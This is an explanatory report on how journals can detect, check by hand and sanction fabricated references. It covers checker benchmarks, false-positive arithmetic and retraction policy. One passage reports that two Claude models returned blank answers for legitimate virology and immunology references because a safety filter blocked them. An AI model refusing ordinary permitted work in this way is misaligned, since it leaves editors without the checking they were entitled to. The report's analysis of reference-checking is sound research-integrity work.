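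A more natural test used 341 references to journal articles that ChatGPT had written for short literature reviews on 42 topics, from the humanities to the natural sciences. William Walters and Esther Wilder had checked them all by hand for a study published in 2023. Bibtex-updater caught all 139 invented works and wrongly flagged 13 of the 172 good references, or 7.6%. It caught only three of the 12 real works cited with the wrong authors.

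GPT-5.1 did far better here than on the main test. With bibtex-updater as its only tool, its false positive rate was 4.5%, compared with 47.0% with the same setup on the machine learning papers. Kim and colleagues think this is because the good references were ordinary journal articles with clean matches in the databases, so the model rarely had to interpret a partial match.

HALLMARK's most encouraging result for a journal is probably that database lookups are very good at detecting works that a model has invented outright. However, the researchers had removed books, chapters and websites, about a third of the original references, because the checkers could not look them up.

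### CiteAudit

*CiteAudit*, which first appeared in February 2026, tests checkers on 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations. For the generated part, the researchers made 2,500 fakes by altering real references and mixed them with 3,586 real ones. The real-world part has 467 fakes and 2,889 real references, taken from manuscripts and scholarly records. The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts.

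| Checker | Detection rate, generated | False positive rate, generated | Detection rate, real-world | False positive rate, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own tool | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

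The paper's claim that the two sets of results are strongly consistent is hard to accept. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the generated part but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world part. Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, flagging a smaller share of real references in the real-world part. The paper's statistical evidence for consistency is that GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both parts, but that comparison leaves out the real references, where the results mainly differ.

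The paper does not explain these swings, but it reports that the commercial models, when tested through their web interfaces, did not reliably search even when told to. Whatever the cause, a false positive rate measured on tidy references may be a poor guide to the rate on untidy ones.

GPTZero's 47% false positive rate also looks odd given that its screening at ICLR flagged only 1.3% of citations, so its false positive rate there cannot have been much higher than that. Presumably the conference's system flagged only the worst cases or used a different version of the product. A publisher that buys such a service needs error rates for the settings it will use.

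The paper's own tool scored well ahead of the others, but its developers ran the test. The tool also applies much the same rules that the developers used to label the test references, which must have helped. GPTZero's designers weren't told in advance that a citation with the wrong journal name would count as fake.

### What counts as a bad reference

Developers and conferences disagree about whether a reference to a real work with some details wrong is a "hallucination". The Lancet audit did not count such references. *CiteAudit* counts them if any essential detail is wrong, including the authors, venue or year. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an earlier study by the makers of HalluCiteChecker, used a standard between these two. It looked for fake references in papers from ACL's conferences and counted a reference if no such paper turned up, or if the closest paper differed on at least two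 key details, such as title, authors, venue or page numbers.

The table shows how different rules would treat a reference that gives the right title, journal and year of a real paper but lists the wrong authors.

| Rule | What counts | Real paper, wrong authors |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet audit | The title matches no existing publication | Does not count |
| ICML 2026, a large AI conference | No document has a title anywhere near it | Does not count |
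| *HalluCitation Matters* | Nothing found, or two or more key details wrong | Does not count |
| ICLR 2026 | The work does not exist, or its details are "egregiously incorrect" | Unclear |
| Lee | Any wrong detail, graded as minor or major | Counts as minor |
| *CiteAudit* | Any essential detail wrong | Counts |

Kim and colleagues found no definition of a hallucinated reference in ACL's statement about the papers it rejected.

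The choice of rule can change which tool scores best. Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types are plainly real works with wrong details, such as a paper credited to the wrong conference. They make up 27% of the bad references in its second public portion of 831 entries. Kim and colleagues scored the checkers on that portion in three ways, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. This combines missed bad references and wrongly flagged good ones into a single number, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

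| Checker | Wrong details count as bad | Such references left out | Wrong details count as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The cascade flagged 99% of the references in those four groups, and bibtex-updater only 60%. The cascade is therefore better for a journal that wants to find every mistake. For a journal that wants to find only works that don't exist, most of those flags are false alarms, and bibtex-updater, the simpler tool, performs slightly better. When the researchers scored such flags as errors, 16 of the 20 set-ups they compared changed rank.

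Even this understates the problem for a journal that follows the Lancet definition. Kim and colleagues describe the other ten types as works that do not exist, but they made several of them by changing something other than the title in a real reference, such as by adding a DOI that does not work, an invented conference name, a future publication year, or another paper's authors. Under the Lancet definition, these would mostly be reference errors. Together with the four types above, they make up as many as 60% of the bad references in the main public portion. The proportion is also 60% in *CiteAudit*'s generated part, where 1,500 of the 2,500 fakes keep the real title and change only the authors or other details.

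So the headline detection rates mostly don't measure how well the tools detect fabricated references. HALLMARK labels every entry by type, so readers can separate the results for fabricated references from the rest. In the main public portion, bibtex-updater caught every wholly invented reference and every invented title listed under real authors' names. GPT-5.1, working from memory, caught 93% of the first type and 89% of the second, but only 45% of real titles with swapped authors.

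*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) also argues against yes-or-no verdicts, because different faults call for different responses. Its system sorts references into 12 categories, probably more than a busy editor needs, and groups them as real, potential or hallucinated. It comes with a test set of 2,450 citations.

Ordinary mistakes can easily outnumber fabricated references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found that most suspicious references had wrong details or ordinary irregularities, or were legitimate variants. Manual checks found fabricated information in 30 references across 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

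### Whether the results carry over to medicine

Medical reference lists are messier than those in machine learning, where a few conferences dominate and records are tidy. They include guidelines, trial reports and articles from thousands of journals.

When Kim and colleagues tested bibtex-updater on 500 references from biomedicine and other areas of computing, its false positive rate rose to 37.5%. They attributed much of this to noise in the biomedical records, such as initials instead of first names and confusion between online and print years. They also tested it on a cleaner set, which had 152 good biomedical references from 2021 to 2023 and used Crossref's version of each field. The rate fell to 11.2%, but the tool left most of the good references undecided.

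They treat the lower figure as the tool's true performance, but the higher one may be closer to the truth for a journal. Most medical journals print authors' initials in references, so a medical editor would not consider them noise. A publisher could do some of the same cleaning by fetching the Crossref record first, but only for references with a correct DOI.

The cascade settled nearly all of the references that bibtex-updater had left undecided in the cleaner set. It caught 97.5% of the bad ones, but its false positive rate was 18.9%, about five times the 3.7% on machine learning papers. At these rates, a manuscript with 40 good references would get seven or eight false flags instead of one or two.

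Without search, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 10.5% of the 2021–2023 biomedical references, compared with 41.1% of the machine learning ones, so biomedical subject matter does not seem to be the obstacle. The problem was recent papers. The 11 models tested without search flagged between 95% and 100% of genuine biomedical papers from 2026, usually because they treated 2026 as a future date. Medical authors are expected to cite the latest evidence, so a model without search is useless for checking their references, however well it scores on older papers.

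Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 also returned blank answers for five of the 152 good biomedical references, all on virology or immunology, because a safety filter had blocked them. A test on computing papers would never reveal this problem, which a journal of infectious diseases might run into regularly.

A medical publisher would learn more from a trial on its own manuscripts than from any of these tables. It could take reference lists that its staff have already verified, including references to books and guidelines, and add fake references generated by several current language models. About 500 verified references would be enough for a useful estimate of a tool's false positive rate. If the tool flagged ten of them, the rate would probably be between 1% and 4%. The publisher should separately count references to real works that contain wrong details, and ask any vendor to do the same.

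## Reviewing flagged references by hand

A person has to check each flag before a journal acts on it. Most flags will be false alarms, even with an accurate tool, because nearly all references are good.

### How many flags are right

A tool's precision, the share of its flags that are right, depends on its detection rate, its false positive rate and the prevalence of fabricated references (here, their share of all references):

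precision = (detection rate × prevalence) ÷ (detection rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts with 40 references each, or 40,000 references, and checks them with HALLMARK's cascade, which had a detection rate of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. If 0.27% of the references are fabricated, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025, there are 108 fakes and the tool flags 107 of them. It also flags 3.7% of the 39,892 good references, which is 1,476. About 7% of the flagged references (107 of 1,583) are therefore fabricated.

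At the Lancet audit's rate for early 2026, the same manuscripts would contain only about six fakes. The tool would probably flag all six, along with about 1,480 good references, so its precision would be below 0.5%.

Kim and colleagues did the same calculation for the checkers they tested, assuming that 2% of references are bad. They call this figure an estimate because published studies mostly count affected papers, and the share of papers with a bad reference is well above the share of references that are bad. The table gives their results for six checkers and adds each checker's precision if 0.27% of references are bad.

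| Checker | Precision if 2% of references are bad | Precision if 0.27% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater alone | 24.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 16.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| DOI lookup alone | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The order is the same in both columns because it depends only on the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. A journal can therefore use that ratio to compare tools without knowing how many of its own references are fabricated. DOI lookup ranks fourth, despite having the lowest false positive rate of the six, because it catches so few bad references.

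Precision this low also occurs in practice. *Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing education papers, searched by hand for each of 464 suspicious references. Software alone had picked out 239, and people had chosen the other 225 from records that software had flagged. The audit classed 30 of the 464 (6.5%) as hallucinated. Only 13 of those 30 matched no publication, so by the Lancet audit's definition the precision was under 3%.

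### Submissions contain more fakes

Both prevalences in the example come from published papers, and submissions probably contain more fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The 2.2% figure is probably too high for a typical journal's submissions because it excludes manuscripts that arXiv accepted.

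The table shows what each prevalence would mean for the 1,000 manuscripts, assuming that a person spends five minutes on each flag.

| Share of references fabricated | True flags | False flags | Precision | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014% (Lancet audit, early 2026) | 6 | 1,480 | 0.4% | 124 |
| 0.27% (PubMed Central, August 2025) | 107 | 1,476 | 7% | 132 |
| 2.2% (manuscripts rejected by arXiv) | 871 | 1,447 | 38% | 193 |

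A journal has to do most of this work however many fakes it receives, because the number of false flags hardly changes. The checking time per fake found therefore rises as fakes become rarer, from about 13 minutes at the highest prevalence to 74 minutes at the middle one and 22 hours at the lowest.

The figure of five minutes per flag is an assumption. At two minutes, the middle row would be 53 hours, and at ten minutes it would be 264.

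The check takes 132 hours in total, or about eight minutes per manuscript, which is much less time than peer reviewers spend. A precision of 7% therefore seems tolerable, as long as the total number of flags stays low.

The reviewing workload may not stay low at a medical journal. The cascade wrongly flagged 18.9% of good biomedical references in HALLMARK's test, and at that rate the 1,000 manuscripts would produce about 7,500 false flags and well over 600 hours of work. The calculation also treats every reference as either fabricated or correct. If one in four references in medical journals contains an error, as CIDRAP reports, about 10,000 of the 40,000 would have one. A tool that flagged a tenth of these would add 1,000 flags.

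Systems already in use raise far fewer flags. ICLR's screening flagged 1.3% of citations, which would be about 500 in the example. Frontiers flags about 5% of manuscripts, whereas a 3.7% false positive rate would put at least one false flag on 78% of them if the errors fell at random. Presumably these systems flag only the most suspicious references. The Lancet audit's filters were stricter still. If 91% of the references it reported were fabricated, it wrongly flagged only about four good references in a million. A system can therefore raise very few false flags, but it will probably miss some fakes as a result, and nobody knows how many.

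Kim and colleagues advise journals with limited staff time to choose a tool with a low false positive rate. They would prioritize catching fakes where fakes are common, where missing one would do far more harm than an extra check, or where enough people can review the false alarms. For example, authors checking their own manuscripts can usually dismiss a false flag in seconds.

### Ignoring manuscripts with only one or two fakes

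A journal that tried to save work by acting only on manuscripts with three or more bad references would miss most of the problem. In the Lancet audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references, so this rule would have let them through. The other 246 papers contained at most 1,482 of the 4,046 fabricated references, so the rule would have missed at least 63% of the fabricated references.

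These percentages may be somewhat too high because the audit checked only references with a PMID. If the audit found two fakes in a paper, there could have been several more among the paper's other references.

The rule would not even save much work, because someone has to check the flags before the journal knows how many references are bad. Counting unchecked flags would be unfair because, with a 3.7% false positive rate, about 18% of manuscripts with 40 good references would get three or more flags.

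Some conferences act on a single reference. ICLR did so in 2026 after people had confirmed the flag, and EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, has a similar rule for 2026. According to GPTZero, which supplies the software, EMNLP may reject a paper with "any unverifiable reference" once senior members of the programme committee have examined it. This wording is worrying because a reference that nobody can verify may still be genuine. Naddaf and Quill report that Nature's journalists could not determine whether the references were genuine in 13 of the 100 publications they checked.

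It seems better to sort flagged references by how easy the cited work should be to find. Grounded AI did this for Nature's analysis, treating a missing paper as especially problematic if the major databases index the journal it supposedly appeared in. An editor with little time could start with those references and leave old books and government reports for later.

### Checking a flag step by step

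The quickest steps should come first, so that most false flags take only a minute or two to clear. Nature's journalists tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked in the cited journal's archive. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) describe a longer search in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They had GPT-4o write six reviews on mental health, looked up all 176 references, and found that 35 were fabricated.

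A manual check starts with the identifier. If it leads to a page with the same title and authors as the reference, the work exists and no further search is needed, though other details may need correcting. Any other result is weak evidence about whether the work exists. In the GPT-4o reviews, 33 fabricated references had a DOI, of which 21 led to unrelated articles and 12 led nowhere. But the DOI was also wrong in 51 of the 135 real references that had one.

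The next step is to search for the exact title in quotation marks in PubMed, Google Scholar and an ordinary search engine. If that fails, it can help to drop the subtitle or try a few of the more unusual words from the title along with an author's surname.

The search should end at the work itself or at its page on the publisher's site, not at another paper that cites it. Google Scholar uses the label "CITATION" for entries it has found only in reference lists. These usually have no link or abstract, but their citation counts can make them look well established. The non-existent work that Tay investigated had 43 citations. Such entries can also spread to library catalogues, where they look like items a reader could order.

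Asking a chatbot is not a safe substitute for checking by hand. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find that work, it said the work existed and pointed to a page on a journal's website. The page belonged to an article that had cited the same non-existent work.

If the search finds nothing, the next step is to open the volume and issue where the article should be. Morley considers this the most effective way to disprove a journal reference. A failed search may only mean that a database is incomplete, but a table of contents shows what the journal published. Morley's example is a reference to "Momentum-space topology in materials", supposedly by T. Holder and others in *Nature Communications*. The journal has no such paper, but the reference would look plausible to a physicist because Tobias Holder has published on related topics there.

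Page numbers help too. A computing education paper from 2025 cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study" as beginning on page 36 of a 2020 conference volume, but no article in the volume begins there. This shows that some detail is wrong, but a citation of a real paper can also give the wrong volume or page number. The evidence that the reference is fabricated is convincing only because the title is missing as well.

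Reviewers can next check the cited authors' publication lists. They can search PubMed by author, and many researchers keep a profile on ORCID, a free registry of researchers, or on a university page. These lists mainly help reviewers find the paper that the manuscript's author meant to cite.

A famous author's name should not reassure a reviewer that a reference is real. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in fabricated references had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. Publication lists also have gaps, so a paper's absence from a researcher's list is only weak evidence that the reference is fake.

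The reviewer can then consider whether the work is a translation or something the databases do not cover. If the citing author may have translated the title, the reviewer can search for the likely original title, or for the author names, year and pages. Library catalogues such as WorldCat are better for books, and the issuing organisation's website is better for reports. A librarian or someone who reads the language can save a lot of time.

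If all this fails, the journal should ask the author for the first page of the cited work or a link to the publisher's page. The request should be neutral, because some of the authors who receive it will have done nothing wrong. An example is, "We could not find reference 17. Could you send us its first page?"

The editor should ask the author for a copy of the cited work, not just a corrected reference. When Marie Atallah sent Retraction Watch (2026) a first list of replacements for the fake references in her bowel surgery article, it also contained non-existent sources. An author who got a fake reference from a chatbot may well use the same chatbot to correct it.

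An author who cannot produce a copy did not necessarily make the reference up. Tay cites a 2003 study in which Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. The rest probably copy the reference from someone else's list, and they can copy a fake one in the same way. The journal should still not print a reference that neither the editor nor the author can find.

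### Who should do the checking

An editorial assistant can do the early steps, but the later ones are easier for someone who knows the subject. Topaz told 林 that clinical knowledge helped his team because they knew what normal references look like in each specialty.

A second person should repeat the search before the journal calls a reference fabricated. The computing education researchers did this for every reference that the first person could not find, and ICLR also had several people look at each flagged paper. At a journal, the second person would need to check only the flags left after the first search, perhaps 100 out of 1,583 in the main example.

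It also helps to record where each person searched and the date. In *Broken citation or academic misconduct?*, Jeremiah (2026) recommends keeping links and screenshots of anything suspicious. An editor will need these if the author disputes the finding.

### Innocent reasons for a failed match

Topaz told 林 that citation problems used to be mostly careless slips, such as a wrong page number for a real article. These slips still cause flags, and so do mistakes the author had no part in.

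In *Testing Our Foundations*, researchers compared references with records in the ACM Digital Library, the archive of a large computing society, and flagged those whose authors did not seem to match. They discarded 450 that the software had linked to the wrong work, and two people sorted the other 828 by hand.

| What they found | References |
|---|---|
| The archive's data was wrong, but the reference in the PDF was right | 229 |
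| Names missing, added, reordered or possibly invented | 225 |
| A real work, with acceptable differences in how the authors cited it | 188 |
| A committee or working group report, which people cite in many ways | 150 |
| A typing mistake or other apparent human error | 22 |
| An odd substitute for "et al." | 14 |

The publisher, not the authors, caused the errors in the largest group of flagged references. In one case, the surname "Chesñevar" appeared as "Ches nevar" in the archive's data. In others, "et al." was missing from the data for a reference that was correct in the published paper. An editor can clear a flag like this by opening the PDF, but a fabricated reference will be wrong there too. Editors should therefore look at the reference in the manuscript before searching for anything, in case the software misread it.

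Committee reports cause trouble because they have no obvious author. Two papers cited the same 2020 report on computing curricula, one under "CC Taskforce" and the other under four people's names. Clinical guidelines probably cause the same problem in medicine. Searching for the title should still lead to a real report or guideline on the issuing body's website, but not to a fabricated one.

Missing authors are usually a human mistake. One paper cited "Neurological divide", a brain-imaging study of writing prose and code, with only four of its six authors, but the title, year and venue were right. By contrast, a reference to a real paper on online training for computing teachers listed four authors, all wrong, and gave a page on which no article began. Someone typing a list in a hurry might leave out two names but is unlikely to replace all of them.

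Morley found a similar case in a published paper, which cited a real study of human fat cells but credited it to the wrong researchers. The three people named had published together, but on gene activity in the brain. By the Lancet audit's definition, these are reference errors, because the titles exist. An editor should still take an entirely wrong set of authors more seriously than a missing name and look closely at the paper's other references. Of the 30 references that *Testing Our Foundations* classed as hallucinated, 17 combined a real title with at least some made-up authors.

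Reference managers, which store and format references, also introduce errors. Jeremiah notes that studies have found mistakes in references from EndNote, Mendeley, RefWorks and Zotero, particularly when users import them from web pages. Mendeley once had a fault that showed the same references for different browser tabs. A fault like that could give an author the details of the wrong paper, but that paper would exist, and the author could probably find the page they had meant to save.

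A broken link alone is weak evidence that a reference is fabricated, since neither the genuine tooth-bleaching trial nor the invented mental health review has a working DOI. A title search finds the trial in *Clinical Oral Investigations* but does not find the review anywhere.

For a recent paper, the publisher's own site is the best place to check. Jeremiah points out that Google Scholar can take six to nine months, or more than a year, to update a record.

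A reference to a work that does not exist can still have an innocent explanation. People have always merged two similar papers by mistake or copied a bad reference from somebody else. Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that some authors have documented exactly where the errors got in, for instance when they used a translation tool, and shown that the rest of the paper was reliable. More often, he said, such references reflect broader problems with the content.

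## Rejecting, correcting or retracting

Once a journal has confirmed that a reference in an unpublished manuscript is fabricated, the editor can reject the manuscript or send it back without leaving a public record. If the paper has already been published, the main options are a correction, which is a notice of what was wrong and what has changed, and a retraction, which is a notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper.

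### Manuscripts

Publishers' rules range from withdrawing any submission with a fabricated reference to asking the author to correct the reference. The ICLR and ACL conferences rejected every paper with a confirmed fake.

People disagree mostly about how much one fake reference reveals about the rest of the work. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, David Sanders, a Purdue University biologist known for his work on research integrity, told Grove (2026) that fake references are an easy way to spot badly prepared articles. He asked why anyone should trust authors to scrutinise their data if they can't be bothered to check their references. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared a fake reference to driving 3mph over the speed limit. He said errors can creep in because economics papers usually pass back and forth between several co-authors.

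Editors of British Educational Research Association (BERA) journals consider how severe the errors are and where they appear, then either reject the article or ask the author for corrections.

It seems reasonable to be stricter before publication than after it, because a harsh rejection delays an author by a few months, while a harsh retraction can damage their reputation for years. The rejection letter should name the fake reference so that the author can remove it before submitting to another journal.

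If the editor allows a repair, the author needs to find and read a real source or drop the claim, because deleting the reference alone leaves the claim without evidence. The journal should then recheck the whole revised list, since the replacements may be fake too.

### Spot checks after provisional acceptance

*Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* (Arandjelović, 2026) argues that journals should aim to deter authors rather than help them find their mistakes. Arandjelović was responding to a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* on the Enhanced Games, a proposed sporting event that would allow performance-enhancing drugs. The commentary cited six works to show that the drugs' long-term risks are well documented. He found that four did not exist, one was over 40 years old, and the last did not support the claim.

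He objects that if authors can see the results of automated checks, careless ones will learn to edit a list until it passes, so he would give the results only to editors and reviewers. He would also have journals examine a few references after provisionally accepting a manuscript, chosen partly at random and partly by signs of risk, such as a very long reference list or sweeping factual claims. The editor would check whether each work exists as cited and reasonably supports the claim. For any flagged reference, authors would have to supply details that the journal can verify. They would also have to explain in a separate note how their sources support a few key assertions. Repeat offenders would face escalating sanctions, such as temporary bans on submitting.

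The worry about evasion is partly justified. An author who learns that reference 17 failed the check can replace the fabricated reference with any real paper on the subject, even if that paper doesn't support the claim.

Spot checks are a poor way to find fabricated references. If one reference in 40 is fake and the editor checks five at random, the chance of catching it is one in eight. If 18 of 30 are fake, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. Spot checks would catch the worst manuscripts and miss most of the others. They might deter some authors who fear losing an accepted paper, but software can look up all 40 references, so an editor's time is better spent checking whether the sources support the claims.

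### The case for retracting every affected paper

In their commentary on the Lancet audit, Bauchner and Rivara argue that journals should retract any paper found to contain a fabricated reference. They say that because authors are responsible for the whole paper, retractions might make authors check their references more carefully. According to MedPage Today's *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026), they also call a fabricated reference "consistent with research misconduct" and want journals to treat it that way.

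There are good reasons for this rule. Authors should already have read the works they cite, so checking that those works exist is not much to ask. The rule is also easy to apply consistently, because an editor only has to establish that a cited work does not exist, without judging how much the citation mattered. Authors currently have little to fear from citing such works, since publishers had acted on only about 45 of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

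Sanders supports retraction even when the fake reference was unintentional. He told Grove that retraction is a way of correcting the literature, not a punishment. In his view, unaffected main conclusions are no defence, because readers can no longer trust the article.

A weakness in Bauchner and Rivara's argument about deterrence is that a penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught. A harsher penalty would therefore change little while publishers take no action on nearly all affected papers. Screening every submission would probably deter more people, even with a milder penalty.

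The rule would also apply to many papers, perhaps more than 110,000 from 2025 alone by Nature's estimate. Some of their authors would face serious consequences, whatever Sanders says about punishment. India's main research funder, for example, will soon require applicants to declare any retractions from the past five years. The research integrity sleuth Sholto David warned Grove that penalties tied to retractions could discourage universities from retracting their own bad research.

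### The case for judging by the reference's role

David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Retraction Watch that the decision to retract should depend on how the citation supports the study's results. Topaz agrees and would retract a paper if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, but he thinks correction is more proportionate for one or two that are incidental. He said many of the incidental ones are probably honest mistakes by authors who did not verify what an AI tool gave them.

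The best argument for this position is that a retraction can discard real evidence. Suppose a trial with 400 patients has one fake reference in its introduction. The reference has no bearing on how the patients fared. If the journal retracts the paper, people compiling systematic reviews will probably leave the trial out, and doctors will lose its evidence because of a sentence of background. A correction would remove the fake reference without losing that evidence.

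Somebody has to judge whether a fake citation was incidental, and authors have an interest in saying that theirs was. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report suggested a workable distinction. Citations that give context or serve a rhetorical purpose can be removed without affecting the argument, but those that justify the hypothesis or support the author's position are central to the paper, and losing them might warrant retraction.

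Journals should still address Sanders's concern about trust, which they could do by investigating instead of assuming the worst. Before deciding that a correction is enough, a journal should check every other reference and ask the authors for any data.

### References that function as data

Resnik's position rests on a distinction that he and Mohammad Hosseini set out two months before the audit, in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026). They ask when an AI-invented citation meets the US federal definition of misconduct, which covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Only fabrication could apply, because an invented citation neither steals anyone's work (plagiarism) nor alters an existing citation (falsification). Fabrication means making up data or results, so the question is whether a citation can be data.

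A US government definition describes research data as recorded facts that scientists commonly accept as necessary to validate findings. Citations usually don't count as research data, because most give credit, supply background, justify a method or help to interpret results. Resnik and Hosseini argue that citations do meet the definition in at least two kinds of work, review articles and bibliometric studies (which look for patterns in the published literature).

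In their hypothetical example, a systematic review reports that five out of 100 articles mention a particular side effect of a drug, but none of the five exists. The reviewer has fabricated data, because those articles were the evidence for the finding. Similarly, the data in a study of how many authors papers have would include made-up counts if some of the papers were invented.

They also cite the European Union's definition of research data, which fits their argument less well because it explicitly excludes scientific publications. One could reply that a review's data are what the reviewer extracted from publications, not the publications themselves.

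The distinction is useful for deciding about misconduct but too narrow for deciding about retraction. Suppose researchers use a treatment's expected benefit, taken from a non-existent paper, to calculate how many patients their trial needs. That citation justifies a method, so by this test it is not data, but the trial may be too small to answer its question. When deciding about retraction, the journal should ask whether the conclusions still stand without the reference.

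### Intent and recklessness

PLOS does not automatically classify fabricated references as misconduct. Renee Hoch, its head of publication ethics, told Retraction Watch that the definition of misconduct includes intent, and that institutions, not journals or publishers, decide whether a case meets that definition.

This division of work is sensible because an editor sees only the manuscript and whatever the author chooses to say about it, while a university can ask for drafts and chatbot records and interview the co-authors. Sanders, who wants harsher penalties than PLOS does, also thinks universities should normally investigate, because they have documents that journals lack. He would bring in outside experts once a case goes beyond an initial inquiry, to reduce conflicts of interest.

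Under the US rules, a researcher can commit misconduct without intending to deceive. An institution has to show that the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice, that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the allegation is more likely true than not. Since 2024, the US Public Health Service, which includes the NIH, has defined recklessness as "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

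Resnik and Hosseini argue that leaving an AI tool's references unchecked fits this description, because these tools are well known for inventing references. But they would call it misconduct only where the citations function as data. Some readers of Retraction Watch's report went further, and one could not see how using AI without verifying its output could ever be an honest mistake.

The argument seems right for an author who pastes in a chatbot's reference list without checking it. It does not apply to Topaz, who checked the references in his own commentary and missed a fake. It is harder to say whether it applies to an author who meant to check later but submitted the wrong draft, as Marie Atallah says she did. All three could submit the same fabricated reference, so the paper alone does not show which kind of author wrote it. Proving recklessness is difficult even for institutions, and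 Resnik and Hosseini know of only a few misconduct findings based on recklessness alone.

They consider the objection that their view would swamp universities with allegations. They reply that they are not asking anyone to search the old literature for culprits, and that most hallucinated citations would not qualify. Journals should report cases to institutions where appropriate, and penalties should reflect how serious and frequent the offence is.

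The same question arises when an AI agent carries out much of the research. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* argues that the human scientist should answer for citations the agent invents, since otherwise nobody would. It acknowledges that this may look harsh, because heads of research teams do not usually take full responsibility for their staff's misdeeds.

A journal can retract a paper because the evidence is unreliable, without first deciding whether anyone is to blame. It can leave that decision to the institution.

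### COPE and ICMJE

Journals often seek guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow. According to Arandjelović, COPE treats falsified references as serious misconduct, and the ICMJE emphasises in its 2025 recommendations that authors are responsible for the accuracy of their references.

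Both positions support taking a fabricated reference seriously, but as he describes them, neither settles whether a single fake calls for a correction or a retraction. His source for COPE's view is a case from 2010, when a false reference was better evidence of intent than it is now. Before chatbots, somebody usually had to make one up, although other authors could then copy it.

Nature reported that publishers had still not decided by spring 2026 what to do about hallucinated citations in published papers.

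### arXiv's one-year ban

The preprint server arXiv penalises authors as well as dealing with the paper. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the policy on 14 May 2026. As Tay notes, Dietterich used a thread on X rather than a formal arXiv page, but he also explained the policy in an interview with Nature.

The ban applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output. Dietterich's examples, reported by 404 Media, include hallucinated references, a chatbot's comments left in the text, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers. He reasons, much as Sanders does, that once arXiv finds such evidence, it cannot trust anything else in the paper.

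The penalty bars authors from posting to arXiv for a year. After that, they can post only work that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Economist Writing Every Day (2026) reports that the penalty covers all listed authors, presumably including those who did not work on the reference list. A moderator and a section chair must both confirm the problem, and authors can appeal, according to AI Directory.

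A non-existent reference is good evidence that the authors did not read the work they cited. It is weaker evidence that a language model wrote the reference, because the authors could have copied it from another paper. That distinction might matter in an appeal, since the announced rule concerns unchecked AI output.

Critics have called the ban too harsh for a first offence. Some also say the condition imposed after the first year amounts to a lifetime ban on preprints, since the point of a preprint is to share work before peer review. The second objection seems fair, and a time limit on the condition would address it without weakening the initial penalty.

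Others think the ban is about right or too lenient. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who has reported suspected fake references in education journals, told Grove that a year should be the "absolute minimum". David thought the policy reasonable at first glance and said others might adopt it if it works. Miller expects hallucinated references to disappear within a few years, or even months, which would leave few cases for the policy to cover.

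There seem to be no published figures on how many authors arXiv has banned. Integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

arXiv's workload supports their doubts. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. If just 2% of the submissions contained a fabricated reference, moderators would have to document about 800 cases a month, and a section chair would have to confirm each one. Without automated screening, the ban will mainly affect authors whose fabricated references a moderator happens to notice.

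In October arXiv began limiting submissions, to two papers per author per month according to 澎湃新闻 (2026). Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. It should reduce the workload, but it also restricts careful authors.

### Two cases

The audit's most extreme case was the cancer-journal paper in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The paper was about ways of joining the ureters to a piece of bowel to divert urine. According to CIDRAP, each fake reference matched that narrow subject, named real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024.

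The other case is a hypothetical trial of early walking after hip-fracture surgery. Its data are sound, but one of its 40 references does not exist. That reference appears in the introduction, after a sentence about how common delirium is in older patients.

| Position | 18 of 30 references fabricated | One fake in a trial's introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Bauchner and Rivara | Retract | Retract |
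| Resnik and Topaz | Retract if the fakes are central to the conclusions, as so many almost certainly are | Correct |
| Arandjelović | Formal review, probably leading to retraction | Correct quickly and prominently |
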